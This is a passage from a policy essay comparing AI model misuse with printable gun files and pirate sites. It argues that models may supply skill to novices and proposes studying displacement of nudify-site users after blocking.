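The comparison with guns may also be too reassuring. A Liberator file contains only the gun's shape, so a user who couldn't get the printer to work had to find help elsewhere. A model can answer questions about each problem as it comes up, so it may supply some of the skill whose absence limited the spread of printed guns. In the biology trial with novices, this help was still limited in mid-2025, but models have improved since.

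These objections weaken the lessons for catastrophic misuse much more than for common abuse. A nudify site, like a pirate site, has a large casual audience, many close competitors and a web address that providers can block. Nobody has published a study of displacement in that market as careful as the British one, but researchers could copy its method. They could use the same kind of browsing records to compare heavy and light users of a nudify site before and after a block, and count how many moved to another site, opened a model hub or stopped.
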